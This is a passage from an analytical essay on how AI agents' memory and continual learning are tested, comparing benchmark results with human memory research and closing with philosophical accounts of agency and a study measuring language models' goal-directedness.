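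The match is loose enough that experts make it in different ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* places an agent's semantic memory in a searchable store outside the model, while *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) places it in the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by classifying a memory's form separately from its location. A skill, for example, may be stored in a text file or in the weights.

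Every kind of memory involves several operations. The first is encoding, which stores the memory. People do much of this without trying, but in an agent, the model or the scaffold has to write information down and may leave out what will matter later.

Consolidation makes a new memory last and connects it with others. According to a theory that Xu and colleagues draw on, the hippocampus stores episodes quickly, and the neocortex slowly extracts general knowledge from them, partly during sleep. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI introduced a process they call "dreaming", which reviews and rewrites an agent's memories between sessions (Bronsdon, 2026, *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*). But rewriting notes does not change the model that reads them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also cites a study in which repeated rewriting made the notes more useful at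 first, but then less useful.

Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six entries before it saw each task. The right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. People also fail to recall things they know, but successfully recalling a memory strengthens it, whereas reading a file leaves the file unchanged.

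Updating changes a memory when the facts change, and forgetting removes it or makes it inaccessible. Text in a file does not fade as a person's memory does, but it can rank so low in search results that the agent never retrieves it again.

### How much people remember

A fair test compares machines with what people actually remember, which is less than most of us assume. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) put 60 young adults into groups of three. Two talked for five minutes while the third played computer chess within earshot, and they switched roles until every pair had talked. They then watched a 20-minute video about astrophysics before the researchers asked them, without warning, to write down everything they could remember of each conversation. They recalled 30% of what they had said themselves, 23% of what their partner had said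 to them and 12% of what they had overheard. Only about 4% of what they wrote was wrong. In an earlier experiment with a week's delay, people recalled about 17% of their own contributions and 13% of their partner's.

Another way to measure memory is to have someone learn the same thing twice. Hermann Ebbinghaus did this with lists of nonsense syllables in 1880 and calculated the savings, meaning the share of the original effort he no longer needed. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject. Dros needed about 31 repetitions to learn a row of 13 syllables and 16 to relearn it after 20 minutes, a saving of 47%. His saving fell to 32% after a day and 4% after 31 days, compared with 21% for Ebbinghaus at 31 days. This measure also works for machines. A bare model that needs five examples to pick up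 a cipher today will need five again tomorrow, so its saving is zero.

People also remember things that never happened. In a standard experiment, they study a list such as "bed, tired, pillow", and many later recall the word "sleep", which was not on it. Coburn, Dogra and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 articles on this effect in *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*. In several of the experiments, people recalled the missing words at a higher rate than the real ones after a day or two, and in one this was still true after two months. Such memories are often vivid and held with confidence, according to *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*. People invented little in the conversation study, possibly because it was not designed to cause errors, as these lists are. Still, a tester should find out how many details people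 invent in the same test before failing a machine for inventing one.

### Whether a stored note is memory

Xu and colleagues object to calling a store of notes "memory". They compare two people who have learned a lesson. One wrote it in a diary and has to consult the diary to use it, while the other has absorbed it and can use it anywhere. In people, as Downes also argued, experience changes the system that does the thinking. An agent's notes change only its prompt, and its weights stay the same however many notes it collects.

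The claim that an agent keeps what it learns in its notes and not in its weights is about mechanism. It is true of any agent with frozen weights, so no test score could count against it. It also implies that deleting the notes will delete whatever the agent gained from them, but that prediction is unlikely to fail.

Xu and colleagues make a riskier one about new combinations. Suppose a job involves k concepts that combine in pairs, which gives N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. An agent with notes can look up the pairs it has stored. For any other pair, the frozen model has to work out the answer from the examples in its context, and it is right at most a share a of the time. With n pairs stored, its accuracy is at most

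n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

so to reach a target accuracy T it must store at least

n = N × (T − a)/(1 − a)

With 100 concepts, there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 0.8 and the target is 0.95, the agent needs 4,950 × 0.15/0.2, or about 3,713 stored examples. A system that changes its weights to learn the rule behind the combinations may need far fewer examples, depending on how complicated the rule is.

But if the model can already work out 95% of new pairs from a few examples, it doesn't need to store the rest, and the predicted gap disappears. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect *a*, the share of pairs the model can work out this way, to stay low for rules that were rare or absent in training, such as a firm's own legal conventions. How low *a* is for the best current models is an empirical question, and I think it is the central one in the dispute.

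The evidence so far is mixed. Xu and colleagues cite one comparison in which agents did better when their reflections were stored in the weights rather than externally, with the largest advantage on unfamiliar types of question, and another in which further training and examples in the prompt generalized about equally well. They acknowledge that they have no experiment on a leading model with equal computing budgets. They say their claim would be refuted if a frozen model with notes consistently matched an updated one on new combinations, given the same experience and resources.

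Putting memories into a model's weights has its own drawbacks. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes a model trained on its user's history, which did well on recent material but forgot facts as they aged. It also could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. A text store did better in both respects. Someone who wants a machine to remember as people do might see the forgetting as an advantage of using the weights, but an employer probably wouldn't.

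### From recall to learning

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* ranks tests by how strongly a pass would support the claim that a system learns from experience. In simplified form, the ladder runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| What the tester does | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a finished history and asks about it | The system can find and use past information | Whether it would keep the information through later work |
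| Teaches something, then asks in a later session | The system stores information and keeps it | Whether it can correct what it stored |
| Changes some of the facts before asking | The system replaces outdated information | Whether its work improves |
| Gives a series of tasks with feedback | Earlier work makes later work better | Whether the gain carries over to other kinds of work |

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is probably the best-known test with a supplied history. It has 500 questions, and the evidence for each is hidden in a long record of chats between a user and an assistant. The standard version has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, and a longer one has 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens. Users reveal facts in passing, as when someone asks for help with insurance for a car they have bought. The questions require a system to find a fact, combine facts from several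 sessions, reason about dates, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, or say that the user never mentioned something. A language model marks the answers, and it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 61% to 64% of the questions with the whole chat history in its context, and 87% to 92% with only the relevant sessions. The commercial assistants ChatGPT and Coze did worse than a model that read the history directly, even on much shorter histories. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on, and Coze often failed to record what users said indirectly.

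Scores are now far higher. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% and describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. Replacing the system's main model with any of seven others lowered its score by at most 3.4 points. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% with a model small enough to run locally. But scores still depend on the set-up. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports only 58% to 66% for its own memory system with smaller models. People would probably do much worse than 95% on a record of this length, although answering a specific question is easier than writing down everything one remembers.

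The claim that AI cannot recall facts from earlier conversations is therefore out of date for systems with a good memory store. But *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer in LongMemEval is something a participant explicitly said. None of the questions test whether a system can predict how the user would behave in a new situation, and a system at the top of LongMemEval can score near the bottom on tests of that. LongMemEval also doesn't measure skill. Xu and colleagues argue that a system could get nearly full marks by storing and retrieving information better, without learning anything.

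GPT-5 scored zero on the memory-storage tasks of Hendrycks and colleagues, which are more demanding because the system must carry information into a new session. Four of the ten points are for associations, three for the gist of stories, films and events, and three for exact recall. The tester might introduce several fictional people and later ask for the botanist's hobby, or present a 3,000-word story and later ask about its plot. Other tasks involve a phone number, a limerick and a circuit diagram. Most of the tasks come after "48 hours' worth of experiences". After a week's worth, the system must follow a user's preferences, such as a particular way of signing formal emails, without a reminder, or carry out a data-cleaning procedure it learned earlier.

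These are good tasks, but two details need work. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say what 48 hours' worth of experiences is for a machine. Two idle days do not change a file or frozen weights, so the tester has to specify how much material the system processes before recall and how similar it is to what the system must remember. The human standard is also doubtful. Given a set of 10 to 20 words, the system must recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be right. Judging by the research on word lists, many well-educated adults would fail this after two days unless they had rehearsed.

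Correcting outdated facts is harder than storing them. In a test Bronsdon reports, an agent that only added notes did worse after the facts changed (0.21) than an agent with no memory (0.31). An agent that retired its outdated notes scored 0.95. Bronsdon's own agent reported that a vendor's approval was still pending a week after he had cleared it. A good test records how long a system keeps making the old mistake and whether the correction damages memories that were still right. These faults may not show in the final answer, so *MemOps* (2026) scores the use of outdated values separately. One model in that study had the third-highest accuracy but only modest scores for handling individual memory operations.

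The strongest tests measure whether an agent's work improves from task to task. Lorica points out that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without improving at them, and recommends comparing it with an identical agent whose memory is wiped between tasks. An agent may succeed on an exact repeat of a task by copying its old answer, so success on a new variant is better evidence of learning, and success on a different task that shares only the underlying method is better still.

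When a system fails, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests checking, in order, whether it kept the information, retrieved it and used it, and whether using it helped. Adding storage helps only with keeping the information. *EvalMem* (2026) studied seven memory systems and traced failures most often to retrieval.

### One test from start to finish

The data-cleaning task is a good basis for a complete test because office workers do similar jobs. The claim to test is that, a week after learning a procedure, the firm's assistant follows it less well than an office worker would.

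On Monday, a manager spends half an hour teaching the "Alder clean-up", a way of tidying one client's order lists. The rules are to delete duplicate orders, convert foreign amounts to dollars and write refunds as negative amounts. Participants practise on five lists and see their mistakes. On Wednesday, in the middle of other work, the manager mentions that refunds now go on a separate sheet.

**Delay.** Everyone does a normal week's work, which includes a similar but different procedure for another client.

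**Probe.** The following Monday, in a new session, the manager asks for the Alder clean-up on 30 new lists without repeating the rules. Ten lists need only the rules that have not changed. Ten contain refunds. The other ten have the same order entered once in euros and once in dollars, which never came up during practice. Recognizing these duplicates requires converting the currency. The manager also asks what Alder wanted done about discounts, which nobody has mentioned, to see who invents a rule.

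**Controls.** One copy of the assistant goes through the same week but loses its notes, logs and any changes to its weights just before the probe. Some workers who never had the lesson also do the lists. Both will get a few lists right, since deleting duplicates is common sense. Another copy of the assistant receives the full record of the week in its prompt. If that copy also fails, the problem is using the information rather than keeping it.

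The human group is forty office workers who are new to the client. They receive a bonus for every correct list and may keep notes. Twenty copies of the assistant go through the week separately, so that a single lucky note doesn't decide the result.

**Scoring.** A list counts only if it is entirely right. Each set of ten lists tests its own version of the claim, which fails if the assistant does at least as well as the workers and clearly better than its wiped copy. These results are invented:

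| Lists | Workers | Assistant | Workers without the lesson | Wiped assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rules | 80% | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Refunds | 70% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Orders in two currencies | 60% | 65% | 10% | 15% |

Here the assistant has kept the procedure and can apply it to a new kind of case, but it often follows the withdrawn rule about refunds. It therefore has memory, but does not update it as reliably as an office worker does.

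A test straight after the lesson helps to separate forgetting from never having learned. Suppose the workers then scored 90% on lists with unchanged rules and the assistant 95%. The share of the lesson's benefit that remains after a week is

(score after a week − score without the lesson) / (score straight after − score without the lesson)

This gives (80 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 88%, for the workers, and (90 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 93%, for the assistant.

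If the assistant kept the procedure in a notes file, these results do not test Xu and colleagues' claim about mechanism. To test their prediction, the firm could train the weights of another copy on the same week's sessions, give it no notes, and compare the two copies on the orders in two currencies. If the copy with notes, whose weights never changed, consistently did as well on the same budget, the prediction would be wrong for this job.

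## Whether added memory closes the gap

The office test ended with two copies of the assistant, one with notes and one with retrained weights. Developers have other ways to add memory to a model, and most of them don't change the weights.

### Additions that leave the weights alone

The simplest is to send the full record of earlier work with each new request. Nobody has to guess in advance what will matter, but rereading the record becomes expensive. If each day's work adds h tokens and the software sends the whole record once a day, then after n days the model has read

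h × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. At 30,000 tokens a day, the rate assumed earlier for the video editor, 125 working days come to about 236 million tokens. A window of a million tokens would fill up in the seventh week. Caching, which saves the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, makes rereading cheaper but does not enlarge the window.

A notes file is much shorter, so its value depends on what the model or the scaffold writes down. *Organon* (2026) describes agents that search for better programs and leave notes for later workers. One agent built a digest from the first line of each report. Every report began with the same statement about verification, so the digest was useless until the agent switched to the line that described the change.

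A searchable store holds past sessions as short entries and can grow without filling the context window, because only the closest matches go into the prompt. But the model still has to act on the entries the search finds. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examined 8,000 attempts at 500 software repair tasks, using four configurations of three memory systems. With each configuration, the agent's success rate was within 0.4 percentage points of its rate without memory, which itself varied by more than that between runs. Most of the entries the agent received were irrelevant, and it ignored 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. The entries it did act on helped far more often than they misled it.

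The order of tasks also affects scores. In *LifeMem* (2026), GPT-4o-mini with a memory store scored 44.1 when similar tasks came together and 39.6 when they came in shuffled order, as office work usually does.

A model can also turn its experience into written skills, which are instructions for doing a kind of task. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated house with two models and four scaffolds. Without practice, the agents completed 3% to 12% of 100 complex jobs, such as tidying a room. In a second condition, they first did two simpler jobs that used some of the same actions. They then completed 16% to 52% of the complex jobs with the full record of the simpler ones in context, and 22% to 38% with only their own written summary. Neither method was consistently better. In one scaffold, GPT-5.6 Terra completed 34% with the summary and 16% with the full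 record, but in another it completed 26% with the summary and 52% with the full record.

One practice job helped the agents a great deal, but further ones brought no consistent improvement. The agents may mainly have learned how the simulator works, for instance that they must walk to a cup and look at it before picking it up. Because they could waste only three steps per job, that one lesson would matter a lot. *ContinualSkillBench* uses longer sequences, with 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains. Doing the subtasks in order generally helped, but the size of the benefit varied widely by model and domain.

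Background summarising, such as the "dreaming" that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced, can merge related entries between sessions. *StaleBench* (2026) shows that merging can make answers less accurate. A larger model combined separate facts about someone's employers into one long career history, while a smaller model left them as short statements. A reader model then answered 61% of questions correctly from the larger model's entries and 83% from the smaller model's. The long histories seem to have led the reader model to give answers from the wrong period. Repeated rewriting can do more damage. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), continuously consolidating lessons from new experience lowered models' scores by 17 to 38 points.

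### Changing the weights

Training a model on its own experience risks catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first described in 1989. Training on a new task changes weights that the network uses for old tasks, so it can lose its old abilities.

A network with only two weights, a and b, can show how this happens. Suppose the old task needs a = 1 and does not depend on b, and training has left the network at a = 1 and b = 0. The new task needs a + b = 0, so training now reduces the error (a + b)². Both weights affect this error equally, so training lowers both by the same amount and stops at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The network can now do the new task but not the old one, although a = 1 and b = −1 would have suited both. Training missed that solution because the new task's error includes no penalty for moving a away from 1.

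The standard remedies all supply this missing information in some way. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, so the error becomes (a − 1)² + (a + b)², which is zero only when a = 1 and b = −1. Another method penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, which keeps a near 1, so training mostly changes b. Distillation penalizes changes in the network's old answers instead of its weights. Developers can also freeze the existing weights and train a small set of extra ones for each new task.

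These methods work less well when tasks conflict. If a third task needs a = 0, no setting of a suits all three, and the system has to recognize which task it is doing. The firm has this problem when one client wants short letters and the others don't. In *Agent-Dice*, Wu, Lou and colleagues argue that agents forget because they fail to separate knowledge that tasks share from knowledge on which they conflict. Their method merges weight updates from different tasks according to how closely their directions agree.

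Researchers call the underlying trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma. Plasticity is the ability to learn from new experience, and stability is the ability to keep using what was learned before. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports that the remedies reduce forgetting but introduce new faults. A system may select the wrong set of extra weights, or two sets may clash when developers merge them. Even a successful edit to one fact can weaken unrelated abilities. A mistaken memory is also much harder to find and delete in the weights than in a file.

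Deployed agents seldom use any of these remedies. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, they adapt mostly by retrieving past reflections, records and skills rather than by further training. Almost all the evidence on whether added memory helps agents therefore comes from systems whose weights never change.

### How a store can make an agent worse

When facts change, an agent that keeps outdated notes can do worse than one with no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran the test of changed facts that Bronsdon reported. An agent had to choose a tool for each kind of file, and the correct tool changed partway through without warning. Each of the 50 runs had 160 tasks. After the change, the agent succeeded on 21.0% of tasks if it kept every note, 30.9% if it had no memory, and 95.0% if it retired contradicted notes.

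Overwriting old notes did not help. One version replaced an entry only when a new method succeeded, and it also scored 21.0%. It kept following the old entry, so it rarely had a new success to record.

Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when a store does harm. Suppose the store presents an outdated entry with probability ξ and the agent follows it with probability η. The entry then spoils a share ξη of the tasks. If the store's correct entries raise the success rate by b, the agent would be better off with no memory whenever

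ξη > b

Suppose the firm's assistant reads a withdrawn rule in its memory file in 60% of its jobs and follows it half the time, causing 30% of all jobs to fail. If the file's other notes prevent failure in only 10% of jobs, deleting the whole file would raise the assistant's success rate by 20 percentage points.

The agents in the tool test followed fixed rules and used no language model. A language model could have noticed that a note had stopped working, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current assistants. In a similar test with changing user preferences, the agent that kept every note scored 13.8% after the preferences reversed, while the agent without memory scored 83.7%. An agent that checked new notes and retired old ones did about as well over the whole test as the agent without memory, so managing the notes this way removed the harm but added no measurable benefit.

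Real models can make the same mistake. *When Memory Lies* (2026) had GPT-4o cross a simulated world with deadly squares. When GPT-4o relied on outdated memories of the layout, it succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. With no memory, it succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. Checking each memory perfectly before use raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points compared with relying on them all. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might be less likely to rely on outdated memories.

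Correcting the outdated fact is not always enough, because the agent may have drawn conclusions from it. Suppose the client asks for short letters, and the assistant infers and records that she also dislikes detailed invoices. If she later asks for longer letters, someone may correct the first note and leave the second. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents answered 90.7% of questions correctly when the stored fact was right but an old conclusion remained. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%.

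Deleting too much is also a risk. *StaleBench* tested a system in which a model reviewed the five nearest entries whenever a new fact arrived, and kept, rewrote or deleted each one. The system wrongly deleted facts about other subjects, and no version of 13.3% of the facts could be found afterwards. Databases handle updates by keeping old records and marking them as superseded. *MoM* (2026) explains that this is harder for agents because they have to infer from ordinary language which record a new one replaces, whereas a database's fixed fields make this clear. The model that makes the changes can also make mistakes, and the model that reads the store can see only part of it.

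### Measuring what experience adds

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory improves later work. It has six sequences of tasks, each with a hidden structure that a system can discover from earlier tasks and use in later ones. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

| Domain | Work | Number of tasks | What experience can teach |
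|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | Answering questions about an unfamiliar product database with few trial queries | 40 | Where the data is and how the database stores it |
| Radio | Mapping the occupied channels from scans | 90 | Which channels exist even when silent |
| Disease | Predicting survival from five biased studies | 20 | Causes that all the studies share |
| Software | Fixing bugs in two projects | 19 | Where the relevant code is and how to test it |
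| Poker | Playing against opponents with fixed habits | 120 | How to exploit each opponent |
| Sales | Forecasting demand for a furniture shop | 12 | Stable growth rates and price effects |

Some of these sequences also change partway through. For instance, after question 20 the database gets new columns and a renamed table, so part of what a system has learned is now wrong.

As in the video-editing test, the control is the same system starting afresh. Asawa and colleagues run each system both ways on the same tasks and calculate

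gain = (R₁ − R₀) / (R_max − R₀)

where R₁ is the score with experience, R₀ the score without it, and R_max the highest possible score. Dividing by R_max − R₀ expresses the gain as a share of the improvement that was still possible.

Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, is a good example. On the database questions, a correct answer without any trial queries earns 1 point, and each query costs a fifteenth of a point. Claude Code earned 22.053 points out of 40 with experience, 13.853 more than without it. Its score without experience was therefore 8.200, and

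gain = 13.853 / (40 − 8.200) = 43.6%

No system did nearly as well as that on average across the six domains. The table gives the average gain, in percent, for each of the twelve combinations of model and memory.

| Memory | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 20.1 | 25.4 | 19.5 | 6.2 | 16.4 |
| Notepad that the model updates | 7.8 | 18.2 | – | 9.4 | – |
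| Mem0, a searchable store | 20.2 | – | – | – | – |
| ACE, a playbook of lessons | 8.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Coding agent with compaction | 14.6 | 23.9 | – | – | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning, with the full history in the prompt, outperforms dedicated memory systems. In-context learning with Sonnet 4.6 had both the highest gain and the highest overall score. ACE cost the most, at about $63 for a run of all six domains, and gained little.

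But the table supports a weaker conclusion. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 produced the same gain as the full history, though its overall score was lower (15.1% against 20.1%). With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better than the full history. The margins of error are often 4 to 9 points, and they leave out some uncertainty because the researchers ran each system only once without experience. The benchmark's short sequences also favor the full history, which would no longer fit in the context window over six months of work.

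Gains also varied widely between domains, which the averages don't show. By the same formula, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a gain of 75% on the sales forecasts, the highest of all the systems there. But at poker, this current style of memory made a capable model's results much worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) over the 120 hands when it started afresh each hand, but only 115 with its notes.

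The full history did not prevent overreaction either. In one sales run, an agent corrected for having overestimated demand in New York by predicting flat sales of about 230 beds a year. After the next round, it treated that as an underestimate and predicted growth from 321 to 580, although the shop's underlying growth rates had not changed.

Gain should always appear beside the final score, since a system can have a large gain because it does badly without memory. In the disease studies, Sonnet 4.6 with its notepad had the largest gain and the lowest final score of the twelve systems.

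Asawa and colleagues also split each gain into a stability part, from the first task after each change, and a plasticity part, from all the other tasks. GPT-5.4 with the full history had almost no stability gain, while Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest. The split is more useful for comparing systems than for comparing the two parts, because only two of the 40 database questions, for example, count towards stability.

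### Newer systems and longer tests

A dedicated memory system has since outperformed the full history on the same benchmark. In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) first tested the entries stored by four existing systems, removing one at a time and measuring the effect on later tasks. Between 12% and 33% of the entries were harmful. Mem0 had the fewest harmful entries, and two systems that turn experience into written skills had the most.

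The researchers' own system, RIKA, separates what the agent observed from what it inferred. If the agent sees that a column holds order amounts, RIKA accepts this at once. If the agent concludes from one task that pending orders never count as revenue, RIKA accepts the rule only after later tasks support it. It also drops claims that later evidence contradicts. All accepted claims go into a file that the model reads in full.

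RIKA had the highest overall score with all four models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the methods it beat included the full history. The finding that plain in-context learning is best is therefore out of date. The short version of the lesson still holds, because RIKA also works by putting text in the context window. Huang and Ma did not test GPT-6 Astra, so their result does not show how much memory adds to the strongest current models.

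The choice of tasks may determine whether memory appears to help. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of sequence in coding, research and language tasks: controlled sequences, designed so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions or evidence, and naive sequences, which did not guarantee this. Memory designs differed clearly in plasticity on the controlled sequences but hardly at all on the naive ones. Gains were often small on naive sequences and on held-out tasks, which test generalization, and memory sometimes harmed performance on both. This may partly explain why *Delivered, Not Used* found no benefit, since its repair tasks came from a benchmark that was not designed for learning from one task to the next.

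*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) resembles a job more closely. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that a system must pass in order. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, checks security and writes a notice for customers. Later levels use findings from earlier ones. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and scaffold, all with frozen weights, and each combination kept its notes and skills through all 120 tasks.

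The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each, and 47.7% with feedback and a second attempt after a failure. It completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median improvement from feedback and a second attempt was 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained more, rising from 27.0% to 40.2%. Some of this improvement may come from the second attempt alone.

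With feedback, Opus 5 passed the first level in 103 tasks and the fifth in 28. Failing a level ends the task, so this drop does not show that its work got worse with experience. Of the tasks that reached each later level, it passed 66% at the second, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. These shares do not prove that it learned, because easier tasks are more likely to reach the later levels.

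The marking is also strict, because a level has about 27 checklist items on average and failing any one of them fails the level. The AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual items. If its errors were independent, it would agree with them on all 27 items only about 43% of the time. Errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure, and one wrong mark often changes nothing because the level fails anyway. But a wrong mark is more likely to fail good work than to pass bad work, so grading errors probably lower the scores.

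The exam's main weakness is that it lacks a control. Its designers point out that measuring how much retained knowledge contributes would require a matched run with memory reset before each task. Without that run, 47.7% could reflect the model's general ability with very little learning. The figure is also a share of work completed, so it cannot be compared with a 25% gain, which measures improvement from experience.

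### Recall, adaptation and accumulated skill

Added memory closes the gap in recall, as the scores on long chat histories showed, although the model without it still cannot carry facts from one session to another. A memory store that never retires old facts will also eventually return some that are wrong.

Added memory only partly gives agents the ability to adapt. Agents do better at new household jobs after practising simpler ones, and they need fewer queries once they know a database. They also overreact to the latest feedback, store false generalizations and sometimes do worse with their notes than without. How much of the gap with people remains is unknown because Asawa and colleagues report no human scores. A gain of 25.4% means that a system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, but human specialists might achieve 30% or 90% on the same tasks.

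Nobody has yet measured whether these systems accumulate skill over months as people do. *EvoLink-Bench* (November 2026) still uses sequences of 9 to 15 tasks. Some memory tests also leave out learning from one's own mistakes, which Patel considers central to learning a job. *Harness the Memory* (2026) points out that one of these tests gives the agent correctly labelled examples instead.

The run of Opus 5 with feedback in *Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to a long job. It took 58.9 working hours, or about a week and a half in an office, and cost $721. Repeating it with memory wiped before each task would show how much the accumulated notes contributed, and would probably cost a similar amount. Paying professionals to do the same 120 tasks would cost far more, but their results are needed to tell whether the agent learns as well as a person.

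## Testing for agency

Claude Code spent almost 59 hours on the 120 tasks of *Continual Learning Exam*, but people had written the tasks and decided their order. Someone who thinks AI lacks agency could accept Claude Code's score but object that it never decided to do the work.

"It has no agency" can mean at least four things. Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant, and a client has not paid a bill. The speaker may mean that the assistant does not act unprompted, so it will not chase the payment until someone asks; that it does not keep to a goal, and gives up after one unanswered email; that it does not choose its own goals, because the firm decided that the money mattered; or that it has nothing at stake, because it is no worse off if the client never pays. A toddler acts unprompted all day but keeps to few of her goals, while a chess program keeps to the goal of winning but plays only when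 someone starts a game. Evidence for one claim may therefore be little evidence for the others.

### Three accounts of agency

Philosophers disagree about which of the four matter. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for an agent. It must be an individual, meaning that its own activity keeps it distinct from its surroundings. It must actively change its relation to those surroundings, not just be pushed around by them. And it must do so according to its own norms, so that some outcomes are better or worse for it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three, because it rebuilds its own membrane, moves itself, and dies without food.

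A model in an agent loop meets at most the second condition. It sends emails and changes files, but a company's staff and electricity keep it running, and its users and training set the standard of success. An agent that had to earn its own server fees would come closer. But if it went bankrupt, its weights would remain on a disk and could be run again, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart.

Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) offers a criterion that is much easier to meet. We take the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. Most people treat a chess computer this way, since nobody could predict its next move by tracing its circuits. Critics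 usually object that a thermostat would qualify too. Dennett accepts that it does, minimally, but a thermostat is so simple that the stance barely helps us predict what it will do.

The stance often works for agents, and it is easy to test. We could tell one group of people an agent's goal and what it has seen so far, and ask them to predict its next ten actions. If they did no better than people who had seen only a list of its most common actions, the goal would not help explain what the agent does.

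Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of five features: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. A profile suits agents well because the features can have different sources. Impact, for instance, depends largely on which tools the scaffold provides.

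| Account | Verdict on a model in an agent loop | What behaviour can test |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde | Not an agent, because it does not maintain itself | Whether it acts on its surroundings |
| Dennett | An agent as far as its goals predict its behaviour | The whole account |
| Dung | A profile that varies with the model and the scaffold | Most of the profile, but acting for reasons only indirectly |

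### Unable, or not trying

A system that fails to reach a goal may have been pursuing it without the necessary skill. To tell the two apart, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared each model with the best result that its own skills would allow. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random choices, and R\* is the average result of a system with the same skills that used them fully. A score of 1 means full use of those skills, and 0 means no better than chance.

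One set of tests puts models in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 readings would cut that to 0.2 cm, so a model that keeps measuring can be fairly sure of choosing the right blocks.

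To find R\*, the researchers gave each model a separate task in which it only had to report one block's height. They then simulated a builder that always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest given the model's errors in that task.

Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17 cm. If its towers average 16.4 cm, its GD is 1.4/2, or 0.7. A second model might measure less accurately, even when measuring is its only task, so that its skill would allow an average of only 16 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, its GD is 1. The second model has the higher GD despite building shorter towers, because it made full use of its measuring skill.

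The second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, the model also had to build those towers while the simulator changed a fifth of the model's actions at random and sometimes inserted Wikipedia passages as a distraction. The last task combined all of this with unknown heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full goal-directedness but appeared to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness measure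 captures something stable about them. Adding "really go for it" to the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, though not to the level its skills allowed.

It may be wrong to describe this shortfall as "not trying", because developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such goals can conflict with stacking blocks precisely. The method also assumes that a model knows how the separate skills fit together. The researchers checked the logs and found that models nearly always had the right idea, although on three tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

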